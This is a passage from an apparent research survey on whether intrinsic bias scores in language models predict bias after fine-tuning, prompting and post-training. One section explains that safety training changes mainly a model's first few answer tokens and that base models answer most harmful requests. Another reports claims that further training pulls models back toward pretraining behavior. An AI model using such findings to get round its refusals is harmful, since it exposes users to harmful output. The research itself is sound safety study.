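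- **Pretraining.** Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, compared five BERT models that differed only in their pretraining seed. They measured how much more likely each model found "he" than "she" before 923 professions. The scores of different runs correlated at only about 0.60.

Tang and Jiang also followed one RoBERTa model through the second half of its pretraining, when its prediction error had stopped improving. Each profession's score kept changing, with a standard deviation between 21% and 95% of its mean. Static embeddings look steadier. In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) trained 32 copies of each embedding with different seeds, and the scores of most words had a reliability above 0.6. But scores computed with three different formulas agreed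 poorly with each other.

Variation between pretraining seeds is noise when researchers test one public BERT checkpoint to draw conclusions about BERT's design or training text. But a company that builds its product on that checkpoint needs to know about the checkpoint's peculiarities, because they can affect the finished system. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) describes coreference systems trained on several BERT models that differed only in seed. It scored bias by how closely each system's pronoun choices followed the real gender balance of occupations. The scores, averaged for each pretraining seed, had a mean of 0.45 and a spread of 0.11 across seeds, about twice the 0.05 spread expected if the pretraining seed made no difference. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) also found that coreference systems built on the same pretraining run clustered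 together in how strongly they linked gender and occupation. So something in the pretrained checkpoint did affect downstream bias in these experiments, even though the usual intrinsic metrics predict that bias badly.

### The number of models

A few models can line up by chance. The usual standard counts a correlation as significant if unrelated scores would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. UConn's *r Critical Value Table* gives the smallest values that pass:

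| Models compared | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.71 |
| 19 | 0.46 |

Cao and colleagues had one of the larger samples, with 19 models. Even with that many, the observed correlation of 0.38 from the example above would not be statistically significant, though the true correlation is 0.7. Only about one in three teams repeating such a study with 19 new models would find a significant correlation. A team that observed 0.38 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.09 to 0.71, so its result would be consistent with either a useless metric or a good one.

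With seven models, about one study in eight would reach significance. Those that did would report a correlation of at least 0.75, roughly twice what the same noisy tests would show in a large sample. Small studies can therefore produce both the many null results and the occasional strong correlation, even if the metrics do not really differ. The strong correlations in Delobelle and colleagues come from a similarly small sample of five models.

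### Choosing between two models

A correlation is easier to judge as a rate of correct choices. Suppose a developer takes two models at random and picks the one with less upstream bias. If the two scores follow a bivariate normal distribution (both bell-shaped, with a straight-line relationship), the chosen model also has less bias downstream with probability

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The formula comes from geometry. The upstream and downstream gaps between the two models have the same correlation r as the scores themselves. After rescaling, each pair of gaps can be drawn as a point in a round cloud. The two gaps are the point's positions along two lines that cross at the cloud's center at an angle θ, where cos θ = r. The gaps have opposite signs only in two wedges of angle θ each. These wedges cover 2θ of the full 2π around the center, so the order reverses with probability θ/π.

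| Correlation | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, illustrate the conversion with the heights of fathers and sons, which correlate at 0.40. If one man is taller than another, there is a 63% chance that his son is also taller than the other man's son. *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009) shows that Kendall's τ equals (2/π) arcsin(r) under the same assumption, so the conversion also matches the pairwise counts used to calculate τ.

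The percentages are averages over all pairs of models, including many with nearly equal upstream scores. A wider gap predicts downstream order better, but at r = 0.3, even two models two standard deviations apart upstream keep their order downstream only 67% of the time.

Only noise in the upstream test affects this decision, because the developer chooses using the upstream score but users experience the model's actual behavior, not a noisy measurement of it. In the earlier example, the relevant correlation is therefore 0.7 × √0.5, or about 0.49. The developer would choose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 75% if the upstream test had no noise.

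### Comparing occupations inside one model

The conversion needs a correlation across models. Many studies instead compute one across items inside a single model, so that each data point is an occupation. That is a different question, and the answers can conflict. In this invented example, positive numbers mean that a model links the occupation with men and negative numbers that it links it with women:

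| Occupation | Model A upstream | Model A downstream | Model B upstream | Model B downstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 40 | 10 | 24 | 20 |
| Physician | 20 | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Secretary | −20 | −5 | −12 | −10 |
| Nurse | −40 | −10 | −24 | −20 |
| Average size | 30 | 7.5 | 18 | 15 |

In both models, the occupations keep the same order and proportions from upstream to downstream, so the correlation across occupations is 1. Model A is more biased than Model B upstream but has half its bias downstream, because adaptation divided A's scores by 4 and B's by only 1.2. Dividing all of a model's scores by the same number doesn't change the correlation within that model, so that correlation can't show which model will be more biased downstream. The same limit applies to the correlations across occupations that Steed and colleagues report.

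This happened in the experiments of Sivakumar and colleagues on 40 occupations. On sentences whose grammar settles who the pronoun refers to, Llama 3 8B's bias fell from 27.73 in its word probabilities to 7.30 when a prompt asked it to choose an answer, with no solved examples. Falcon 40B's bias fell only from 19.20 to 11.04. Llama went from the more biased of the two to the less biased, although the correlation across occupations was 0.98 in Llama and 0.97 in Falcon. (The published figures for Mistral in this setting repeat Llama 3 8B's row exactly, so they can't support a comparison.)

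Most of Llama's improvement came from getting more answers right. Its word probabilities identified the correct person in 94% of stereotypical sentences but only 67% of anti-stereotypical ones, a gap of nearly 28 points. With the prompt, these figures rose to 98% and 91%, a gap of about 7 points. The stereotype still affected the result where grammar gave no answer, and bias in those cases rose slightly, from 46.01 to 48.69.

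The four models' averages for word probabilities and for prompts with a few solved examples correlate at 0.85, below the 0.95 required for statistical significance at the 5% level with only four models. Without Llama 3 70B, the correlation is −0.26.

The models that Sivakumar and colleagues call "base models" in their main experiments had already been instruction-tuned, meaning post-trained on examples of following instructions. Those results therefore show what prompting does to a post-trained model. For Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B, the researchers also tested the true base models, from before instruction tuning. Across occupations, the word-probability biases of the true base models correlated with those of their tuned versions at 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. After tuning, the average bias fell from 40.87 to 34.06 in Mistral and from 30.93 to 29.46 in Falcon. The true base version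 of Mistral started out more biased than that of Falcon, but with a few solved examples in the prompt it was less biased, at 23.48 compared with 26.22.

All the occupations in WinoBias have a gender stereotype, which makes very high correlations easier to reach. If half of them had a true bias of 30 points toward men and half had 30 points toward women, and each measurement added independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 points, the two measurements would correlate at 0.90 across all occupations. Yet neither measurement could predict which of the male-leaning jobs would score higher on the other. The reported figures also treat five runs per occupation as separate data points, which makes the p-values far smaller than 40 occupations justify.

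In an earlier version of the study, the level of bias changed substantially between instructions while the correlation barely changed. Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, told models either to avoid gender stereotypes or to embrace "misogyny and gender bias". With a few solved examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B's average bias was 23.19 under the first instruction and 31.05 under the second, and the correlation with its word probabilities was 0.97 and 0.98 respectively. Across all models and instructions, the correlation never fell below 0.92.

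Word probabilities did not predict every kind of bias this well. On a question-answering test, the lowest correlation within each category was 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality.

### Why prompting preserves more than fine-tuning

Sivakumar and colleagues measured bias the same way, on the same sentences, before and after prompting. Their high correlations could therefore come from well-matched metrics, the unchanged weights, or both. Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin (2025) compared the kinds of adaptation directly in *The Gaps between Fine Tuning and In-context Learning in Bias Evaluation*. They correlated three intrinsic metrics with bias in three tasks, using eight small models with 61 to 256 million parameters. The models learned each task through ordinary fine-tuning, through training small added modules called adapters, or from 16 examples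 in the prompt.

| Adaptation | Range of the nine correlations across models |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.02 to 0.25 |
| Adapters | 0.15 to 0.30 |
| Examples in the prompt | 0.29 to 0.44 |

Prompting had the highest correlation for all nine pairs of metrics. But with only eight models, a correlation must reach 0.71 to be statistically significant, and every value here is well below that. The nine comparisons also use the same eight models, so they are much weaker evidence than nine separate studies would be. Even if the correlation of 0.44 is accurate, a developer relying on it would pick the less biased of two models only about 65% of the time.

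The difference may arise because a prompt changes only the model's input, while fine-tuning adjusts its weights to fit new examples. With prompting, the weights that produced the word probabilities also produce the answer, so any association stored in them can still influence it. Ordinary training objectives contain no reward for keeping old associations. Kaneko and colleagues measured how far methods for reducing bias moved a model's internal state on the same inputs. The cosine similarity to the original model was 0.73 to 0.87 for prompt-based methods and 0.51 to 0.70 for methods that trained weights. In a preliminary look inside their models, Sivakumar and colleagues found that the activity of the attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, was also very similar before and after prompting.

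However, the pattern across occupations can change even when the weights do not. When Sivakumar and colleagues began each prompt with reversed stereotypes, such as a statement that all flutists are men and all drummers are women, the correlation across occupations dropped to −0.62 in Llama 3 8B and −0.80 in Llama 3 70B, but stayed at 0.87 in Falcon. Adding irrelevant sentences such as "all people are alive" left Llama 3 8B's correlation at 0.98, so the content of the reversed stereotypes caused the drop.

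Instruction tuning changed the weights of Mistral and Falcon but left the order of occupations in each model almost the same, so changing the weights does not always change the pattern. The content of the new training data probably matters more than whether a model is trained further. The biographies used to train an occupation classifier contain far more information about which jobs men and women hold than general instructions do.

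## How fine-tuning data determines bias in the finished classifier

To find out whether upstream bias causes downstream bias, researchers have to change the bias in a pretrained model, fine-tune it, and check whether the finished system's bias changes too. Steed and colleagues ran such experiments with two classifiers built on RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter model that predicts hidden words in a sentence, and based on the results, they advised focusing on the fine-tuning data. In some other experiments, upstream bias or upstream improvements did carry over, and the differences between the cases help explain when pretraining still matters.

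### Changing the pretrained model

One of the two classifiers predicts a person's occupation from an online biography. Its dataset has over 400,000 biographies from 28 occupations. Steed and colleagues used a version without pronouns, so the classifier could infer gender only from other clues, such as the word "mother". For each occupation, they divided the true positive rate for people whose original biography used "she" by the rate for those whose biography used "he". The classifier correctly identified surgeons about 1.3 times as often when the original biography used "he" as when it used "she".

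The matching upstream measure comes from the pretrained model's word probabilities:

upstream bias = log(p_she / π_she) − log(p_he / π_he)

Here p is the probability of a sentence such as "she is a surgeon", and π is the probability of the same sentence with the occupation hidden. Dividing by π removes any general preference for one pronoun.

The other classifier flags toxic comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The downstream measure is how often it wrongly flags harmless comments that mention one of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim", compared with its overall false alarm rate. For the upstream measure, the pretrained model completed sentences about a person from each group, and a sentiment classifier rated how negative the model's 20 most likely words were.

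They then changed the pretrained model in several ways before fine-tuning it. In one version they skipped pretraining and started from random weights. In others they added random noise to the word embeddings. For the biographies they also used SentDebias, an algorithm that estimates which directions in the embedding space carry gender and subtracts them. For a single direction v of length 1, a word vector h becomes

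h − γ(h · v)v.

The part of h along v is multiplied by 1 − γ. The standard setting, γ = 1, removes that part. Steed and colleagues used values as high as γ = 50, which reverses it and makes it 49 times as large.

The table gives the correlation between each altered version and the original, across occupations or identity terms. A low correlation means the pattern of bias changed.

| Change | Biographies, upstream | Biographies, downstream | Comments, upstream | Comments, downstream |
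|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | −0.08 | 0.93 | −0.21 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Uniform noise | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| SentDebias, γ = 50 | 0.87 | 0.96 | – | – |

For biographies, skipping pretraining erased the upstream pattern but left the downstream one almost intact. A model with random weights has no stereotypes from web text to pass on, so the biographies alone must have been enough to produce nearly the same bias. The 0.96 for extreme debiasing would not reveal a change in the overall level of bias, but that level barely changed, and the classifier still favored male surgeons by a factor of about 1.3 at every setting of γ.

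The results are less clear for the comments. Without pretraining, the typical bias fell modestly, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not. Accuracy also dropped from 94.3% to 67.4%, which makes the error rates hard to compare.

### Shared cultural associations

In the unmodified model, upstream and downstream bias correlated at 0.43 for the biographies and 0.59 for the comments. Steed and colleagues attribute this to a confounder, a third factor that affects both. Web text mostly refers to surgeons as "he", and most of the surgeons in the biographies are men. A model can learn the association in pretraining and again in fine-tuning, so the two scores correlate.

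To test the explanation, they ran a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. For the biographies it was

log(downstream ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × upstream bias + β₂ × dataset bias + adjustments for the test sentence and the model version.

Dataset bias is the share of an occupation's biographies that use "she". For the comments, it is how often a term's mentions are toxic. If the confounder explains the correlation, β₁ should shrink once the regression includes dataset bias. These are the results for the unmodified model:

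| Task | β₁ without dataset bias | β₁ with dataset bias | Variation explained, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.043 | −0.068 | 3%, 50% |
| Comments | 0.569 | 0.591 | 7%, 30% |

The biographies fit the explanation well, because the positive link turns slightly negative once the regression accounts for the share of women in each job. For the comments, β₁ hardly changes when the regression accounts for the share of toxic mentions, so that share cannot be the reason for the correlation of 0.59. Either the pretrained model's bias contributed, or the share is too crude a measure of how the comments use each term.

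Steed and colleagues pooled all versions of the pretrained model to estimate effect sizes. In the biographies, a 10-percentage-point increase in an occupation's share of "she" biographies was associated with a 6.5% higher downstream ratio. Reducing upstream bias by 0.3, about as much as SentDebias did for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5%. In the comments, a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of mentions that were toxic was associated with a 6.3% higher false positive rate, and a one-standard-deviation increase in upstream negativity was associated with a 3.7% higher rate.

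However, the pooled estimate for the comments includes the models with noise in their embeddings. The same calculation with the unmodified model's coefficients gives 6.5% for the dataset and 5.9% for upstream bias. Dataset bias clearly has the larger effect in the biographies, but the two effects are similar in the comments.

Fine-tuning also changed the biography model's intrinsic bias. When the researchers repeated the pronoun test after fine-tuning, the model's score depended strongly on the share of women in the biographies and had no detectable relationship with its earlier score.

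### Why balancing the data failed

Steed and colleagues balanced the fine-tuning data by deleting biographies until each occupation had as many with "she" as with "he". The classifier's pattern of bias still correlated with the original at 0.94, and the level of bias stayed about the same. They point out that the counts are only a proxy for what the model learns. Biographies of male and female surgeons can differ in many details of wording, and balancing the counts does not remove those differences, so the fine-tuning data could still be causing the bias.

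Steed and colleagues deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term from the fine-tuning data. The pretrained model's bias afterward still had a correlation of 0.93 with its original bias, compared with 0.09 for a model that started from random weights. The pretrained classifier flagged even the single word "gay" as toxic. Steed and colleagues suspect it had learned from web text that people often use the word as an insult. They therefore advise developers to curate both the pretraining and the fine-tuning data.

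Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, give a mathematical reason why deleting data can fail this way. Take a simple classifier with weights w that gives an input x the probability σ(w · x) of being toxic. For an example with the correct label y (1 for toxic, 0 for harmless), training changes the weights in proportion to

(σ(w · x) − y) x.

Each change is a multiple of the input itself. If a feature is zero in every fine-tuning example, its weight never changes.

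Suppose a toxicity classifier has a feature that is 1 when a comment mentions a certain group and 0 otherwise, and that pretraining has given this feature a weight of 2. If the developer deletes all comments that mention the group from the fine-tuning data, the feature is always 0 during fine-tuning, so its weight stays at 2. In use, the classifier gives a harmless comment whose other words add up to a score of −1 a 27% probability of being toxic. If the comment also mentions the group, the score rises to 1 and the probability to 73%. To lower the weight, the developer would have to include harmless comments that mention the group.

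### Associations that the task data do not mention

In a neural network with many layers, features overlap, so the argument no longer holds exactly. Salman and colleagues therefore tested it on image classifiers. They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and trained a model on the altered collection. Then they fine-tuned the model on other tasks whose pictures contained no squares. The fine-tuned model still misclassified test pictures with an added square more often than a model without the planted bias did.

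Putting the square on more dog pictures made the original model more sensitive to it, but sensitivity after fine-tuning showed no clear trend. In this experiment, an upstream test could have detected the problem but not predicted how bad it would be after fine-tuning.

More natural biases also survived. A model pretrained on images of people with dogs, but not with cats, still associated people with dogs after fine-tuning on images without people. Ordinary ImageNet training, with no planted bias, produced a similar effect. ImageNet models fine-tuned to recognize the ten kinds of object in the CIFAR-10 dataset still reacted to a yellow circle, a cue for ImageNet's "tennis ball" category, while models trained only on CIFAR-10 did not.

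Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) give a language example in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* They replaced the subjects' names in Wikipedia biographies with names from other countries and had models summarize the text. When they changed the French athlete Antoine Richard's name to Naoki Tsukahara, one summary listed his birthplace as Tokyo, although the text still described an athlete from France. For the upstream test, they had the pretrained model complete "[Name] is a citizen of ..." and counted how often it chose the country the name came from. The table compares BART, which tends to rephrase the article, with PEGASUS, which copies longer passages.

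| Origin of the inserted name | BART, upstream | BART, wrong nationality in summary | PEGASUS, upstream | PEGASUS, wrong nationality in summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 71.2% | 27.1% | 44.0% | 4.6% |
| Europe | 54.5% | 13.1% | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| Africa | 35.3% | 3.7% | 15.7% | 1.6% |
| Americas | 14.3% | 2.8% | 12.3% | 0.6% |

The upstream score predicted quite well which nationalities would cause errors within each model, with rank correlations across countries of about 0.8, but it did not predict how often errors would occur. BART's upstream score for European names is only somewhat higher than PEGASUS's for Asian names, yet BART's error rate is almost three times as high. PEGASUS copies about eight words in a row on average and BART about two, so PEGASUS's summaries have fewer places where it can add information that isn't in the source.

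Ladhak and colleagues never altered the bias of a pretrained model, so the confounder that Steed and colleagues describe could also affect their results, since news articles also link names with countries. But when they fine-tuned BART on two cleaner news datasets, the errors became much rarer while the correlations rose to 0.91 and 0.94. Pretraining may have supplied the association between names and countries, and the fine-tuning data may have determined how often the model added unsupported facts. News summaries probably contain few examples that would teach a model to ignore a name's apparent origin.

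*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) describes weight changes that reduce bias in the base versions of Llama and Mistral. The same changes also reduced bias in the instruction-tuned versions, which suggests that tuning on general instruction data had left the models' social stereotypes largely in place. The test measured the models' preference for stereotyped text, so it can't show whether decisions in an application would improve.

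### How much of the network learns, and from how many examples

Fine-tuning can correct an association only if the task data contain evidence against it and the relevant weights can change. Salman and colleagues added yellow squares at random to images from all classes in the fine-tuning data, so that the square no longer predicted the class. This removed the bias when they retrained the whole network. When they retrained only the last layer, part of the bias remained, because the frozen layers processed the square as before and the last layer could only reweight their output.

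In one experiment with faces, a model that had learned to associate men with old age kept doing so after its last layer was retrained on equal numbers of young and old men and women.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, retrained every layer and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They took image models pretrained either to recognize gender or on less gendered tasks, then fine-tuned each on 1,024 photographs to detect attributes such as earrings or brown hair. Pretraining on gender increased the final bias for only 4 of 11 attributes. It had more effect when the attribute correlated strongly with gender in the fine-tuning data and when the attribute was harder to see than gender.

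The number of fine-tuning examples also mattered. For earrings, the two kinds of pretraining led to equally biased classifiers after fine-tuning on about 512 photographs. For bags under the eyes, which are harder to see and correlate more strongly with gender, it took about 4,096.

Small changes to the fine-tuning data had large effects on bias. In one experiment, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes, and the false positive rates for men and women differed by 46 points. Raising women's share to 30% reduced the difference to 27 points with no loss of performance. Raising it to 40% reduced the difference to 5 points, with a small loss of performance.

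Wang and Russakovsky also fine-tuned classifiers to recognize household objects from around the world, using 128 pictures, most of them from richer regions. Pretraining on a more geographically diverse dataset raised accuracy from 8.4% to 13.1%. With the less diverse pretraining, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 21.7% when the share of diverse fine-tuning pictures increased from 10% to 20%, or from about 13 pictures to 26.

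Balancing worked here even though it failed for the biographies. A likely reason is that an image either shows bags under the eyes or does not, so changing the proportions directly changes how useful gender is as a shortcut. In biographies, people may describe the same occupation differently for men and women.

Training fewer weights does not always preserve more bias. When Ladhak and colleagues trained BART with adapters and kept the original weights fixed, the overall rate of wrong nationalities fell from 12.9% to 6.7%. Retraining only the last layer lowered it to 4.6%, partly because the model then copied more of the article. Asian names still caused the most errors by far. They suggest that correcting this unevenness may require changes to pretraining. But *AdvSumm* (2025) reports that adversarial training for summarization lowered the error rates for Asian names, so a different training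 method can affect it too.

### Removing an association or hiding it from the test

An upstream intervention can also fail because it never removed the bias. *How Far Can It Go?* (2023) tested several methods for reducing gender bias inside language models. Each method improved scores on some intrinsic metrics but not all, and the embeddings still contained significant information about gender. A classifier trained on those embeddings can use that information. None of the methods consistently changed downstream bias by itself.

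Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had more success by reducing bias during an intermediate round of fine-tuning. They trained RoBERTa to detect hate speech, with a penalty for relying on identity terms:

total loss = classification loss + α × sum of φ(w, x)² over the listed terms w in the text x

Here φ(w, x) is how much the prediction changes when the term is missing, and α sets the strength of the penalty. They then discarded the classifier's output layer and fine-tuned the rest on a second hate-speech dataset without the penalty. The table adds up the differences between the false positive rate for each identity term and the overall rate, so a lower total is fairer. The datasets come from the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront.

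| Final data (intermediate data) | No intermediate round | Intermediate round without penalty | Intermediate round with penalty | Penalty in the final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab (other half of Gab) | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Gab (Stormfront) | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Stormfront (Gab) | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

The improvement clearly survived when both rounds used data from the same source. When the sources differed, most of the improvement came from the additional hate-speech training. The penalty contributed less than two points, which is within the variation between runs. Applying the penalty in the final round worked best in every row.

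The approach did not work for every task. After intermediate training on biographies, with a different method for removing gender information, a pronoun-resolution system had a 9.3-point gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, compared with 8.0 points without intermediate training.

Jin and colleagues also looked at why the improvement lasts. After training with the penalty, the model relied less on identity terms, and small changes to its weights had less effect on that reliance, so further training was slow to restore it. Freezing the weights to protect the improvement lowered bias further when they moved from Stormfront to Gab, but raised it when they moved from Gab to Stormfront, and the classifiers became less accurate.

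Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, tested a direct intervention on newer models. They asked the models questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" and measured the gap between the probabilities of "women" and "men". Ordinary unlearning, which lowers the probability of the stereotyped answer, made two of the three models choose the opposite answer almost every time. So the researchers added one term to the training objective that penalizes any gap and another that keeps the model close to its original behavior on neutral prompts.

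Next, they fine-tuned the models to predict employment, income or credit risk from personal records written out as text. The downstream columns show how much error rates differ between men and women, before and after the intervention.

| Model | Stereotype gap | Employment | Income | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.275 → 0.265 | 0.300 → 0.280 | 0.130 → 0.240 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.258 → 0.244 | 0.315 → 0.280 | 0.221 → 0.167 |
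| Phi-3 Mini | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.318 → 0.288 | 0.399 → 0.362 | 0.214 → 0.109 |

Eight of the nine downstream figures improved, a significant result on a sign test (p = 0.019), though the nine comparisons are not independent because they share three models and three datasets. The sign test also ignores the size of each change, and the sizes varied widely. The stereotype gap shrank by 85% to 93%, while the differences in employment and income shrank by only 4% to 11%. On the credit data, the smallest dataset, the downstream figure fell by half in one case and nearly doubled in another. A developer who knew only how much the upstream score had improved could not have predicted any of these amounts.

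The records include each person's sex, so a classifier can learn from them how sex relates to income or employment, regardless of what the upstream model had learned. Arzaghi and colleagues also tried adding a copy of each record with the sex reversed. With a frozen Llama model and a simple classifier on top, the employment figure was 0.268 with neither method, 0.258 with unlearning alone, 0.262 with the reversed records alone and 0.167 with both. Gemma and Phi showed the same pattern on employment. One would expect this if the model and the task data each supplied the association, so that removing one source left the other. On the income data, combining the two methods added little for any of the models.

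## What post-training overwrites and what it leaves in place

The data used to turn a base model into an assistant contain relatively little evidence about who holds which job, unlike the biographies used to train an occupation classifier. Post-training can therefore change how a model answers while leaving in place many of the associations it learned in pretraining. An upstream score may stay accurate or become useless, depending on whether it measures those associations or the way the model answers.

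### How a small change redirects an answer

Post-training can greatly change how often a model refuses by changing only how it opens its answers. In an invented example, suppose a base model can open its answer to a harmful request with either "I cannot" or "Sure", and its internal score for "Sure" is 2 points higher. The probability of "I cannot" is then 1/(1 + e²), or 12%. If the model goes on to refuse 95% of the time after "I cannot" and 5% of the time after "Sure", it refuses 16% of requests. If post-training raises the score of "I cannot" by 4 points and changes nothing else, the probability of that opening rises to 88% and the refusal rate to 84%. A test that supplies the opening and measures how the model continues would find no difference between the base and post-trained models.

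Real models have behaved much like this. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on 330 harmful requests. Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% and Gemma to 85.4%. When the researchers started each answer with a refusal phrase, the rates fell to between 1% and 16%, depending on the model and the phrase. The base models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues.

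Qi and colleagues then compared each base model with its safety-trained version, token by token, on a set of harmful answers. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)),

where p(x) is the trained model's probability for a possible next token x and q(x) is the base model's. It is 0 when the two models agree. In the invented example it is 1.52 at the opening and 0 everywhere after. In both real models it was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

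*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this to training. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest well, so the later tokens change the weights little. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as having this weakness, though it relies on the 2024 result. The weakness is avoidable. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a different order of DPO training made the model suppress unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO did, including well after the opening words.

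### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared published checkpoints from before and after each stage of post-training. Reinforcement learning, which in this paper includes DPO, left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Post-training that includes SFT therefore changes most of the weights. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which skipped SFT and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, kept 86% of its weights unchanged.

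The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning changes the model less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does because the model mostly learns from text close to what it would already write. SFT often trains it on text from other sources, which requires a larger shift.

Rounding also hides some changes. These models store their weights in bfloat16, a format with only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) calculates that an update smaller than about 1/256 of a weight disappears in rounding, so a weight of 0.5 would have to move by about 0.002 before its stored value changed. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) took this format into account and found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the unchanged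 share falls as reinforcement learning continues, so long runs probably preserve less.

The number of changed weights is a poor guide to how much behavior changes. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs, this time updating only the minority of weights that had changed in the first runs. The resulting models were almost identical to the models from the first runs and did at least as well on every test.

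### What stays in place inside the model

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, studied where models store facts using pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied the model's internal state from the true statement into its processing of the false one, one layer and one word at a time, and mapped where this pushed the answer toward "true". The maps for the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. The maps are coarse, because the researchers set the weaker half of the range to zero, but they agree closely on which locations are important.

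States copied from the base model into the post-trained model almost always worked, but states copied the other way often failed. Post-training had apparently kept the old representations and added new ones.

The researchers also subtracted the average internal state for false statements from the average for true ones to get a "truthfulness direction". A classifier built on the base model's direction sorted the post-trained model's states into true and false with an accuracy that differed by less than 4 percentage points from that of a classifier built on the post-trained model itself. The same calculation for harmful and harmless requests gave a "refusal direction", which had little in common between the base and post-trained models. A researcher could therefore reuse the base model's truthfulness measurement after post-training, but not its refusal measurement.

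There is less evidence on the output layer, which turns the last internal state into a score for every possible token. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, split this layer's weights into their strongest directions and listed the words most associated with each. In Gemma 2 2B, the lists were the same before and after post-training. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, several changed completely, and one went from brackets to words in several languages. But some clusters of words that Miyashita considered unfit to print were present in both versions of Qwen. Two small models can't establish a general rule, and a cluster of offensive words in the output layer doesn't mean that the model will use them.

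### Reversion toward pretraining behavior

If so much of the base model remains, post-training might also be easy to undo. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that further training pulls a model back toward its pretraining behavior, a tendency they call elasticity. They treat the model as a program that compresses its training data, since a model that predicts a text well needs fewer bits to encode it. According to their theorem, when a small new dataset disturbs the model, its fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

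size of D₁ × loss of fit to D₁ ≈ size of D₂ × loss of fit to D₂

If a model is trained on 1,000 times as much pretraining data as post-training data, its fit to the post-training data worsens 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer one stretches more.

The theorem assumes that the model learns all the datasets together, but developers train on them one after another, so the claim depends heavily on the experiments. In one experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive movie reviews and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. The models that had seen more positive reviews wrote more positively at first, but their positivity fell faster and ended lower. The decline then leveled off, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the models were close to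 their pretraining behavior. They found the same pattern for safe and unsafe answers. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

These results fit the theory, but training on negative reviews would make any model more negative. The team would have had to retrain the models on neutral text to separate a return to pretraining from ordinary learning. Another experiment trained checkpoints on the answers of earlier or later checkpoints, and training on the earlier ones' answers gave a lower prediction error in all 27 comparisons. Some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721), and the two directions used different texts, one of which may have been easier to predict.

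A model can revert only if its weights change, so the risk from elasticity arises when a customer or developer trains the finished model further. An old score from the base model might then become relevant again.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

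ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, and 45 of them (75%) are right. It gives the other 40 with 50% confidence, and 20 of them (50%) are right. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by the number of answers, is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 percentage points.

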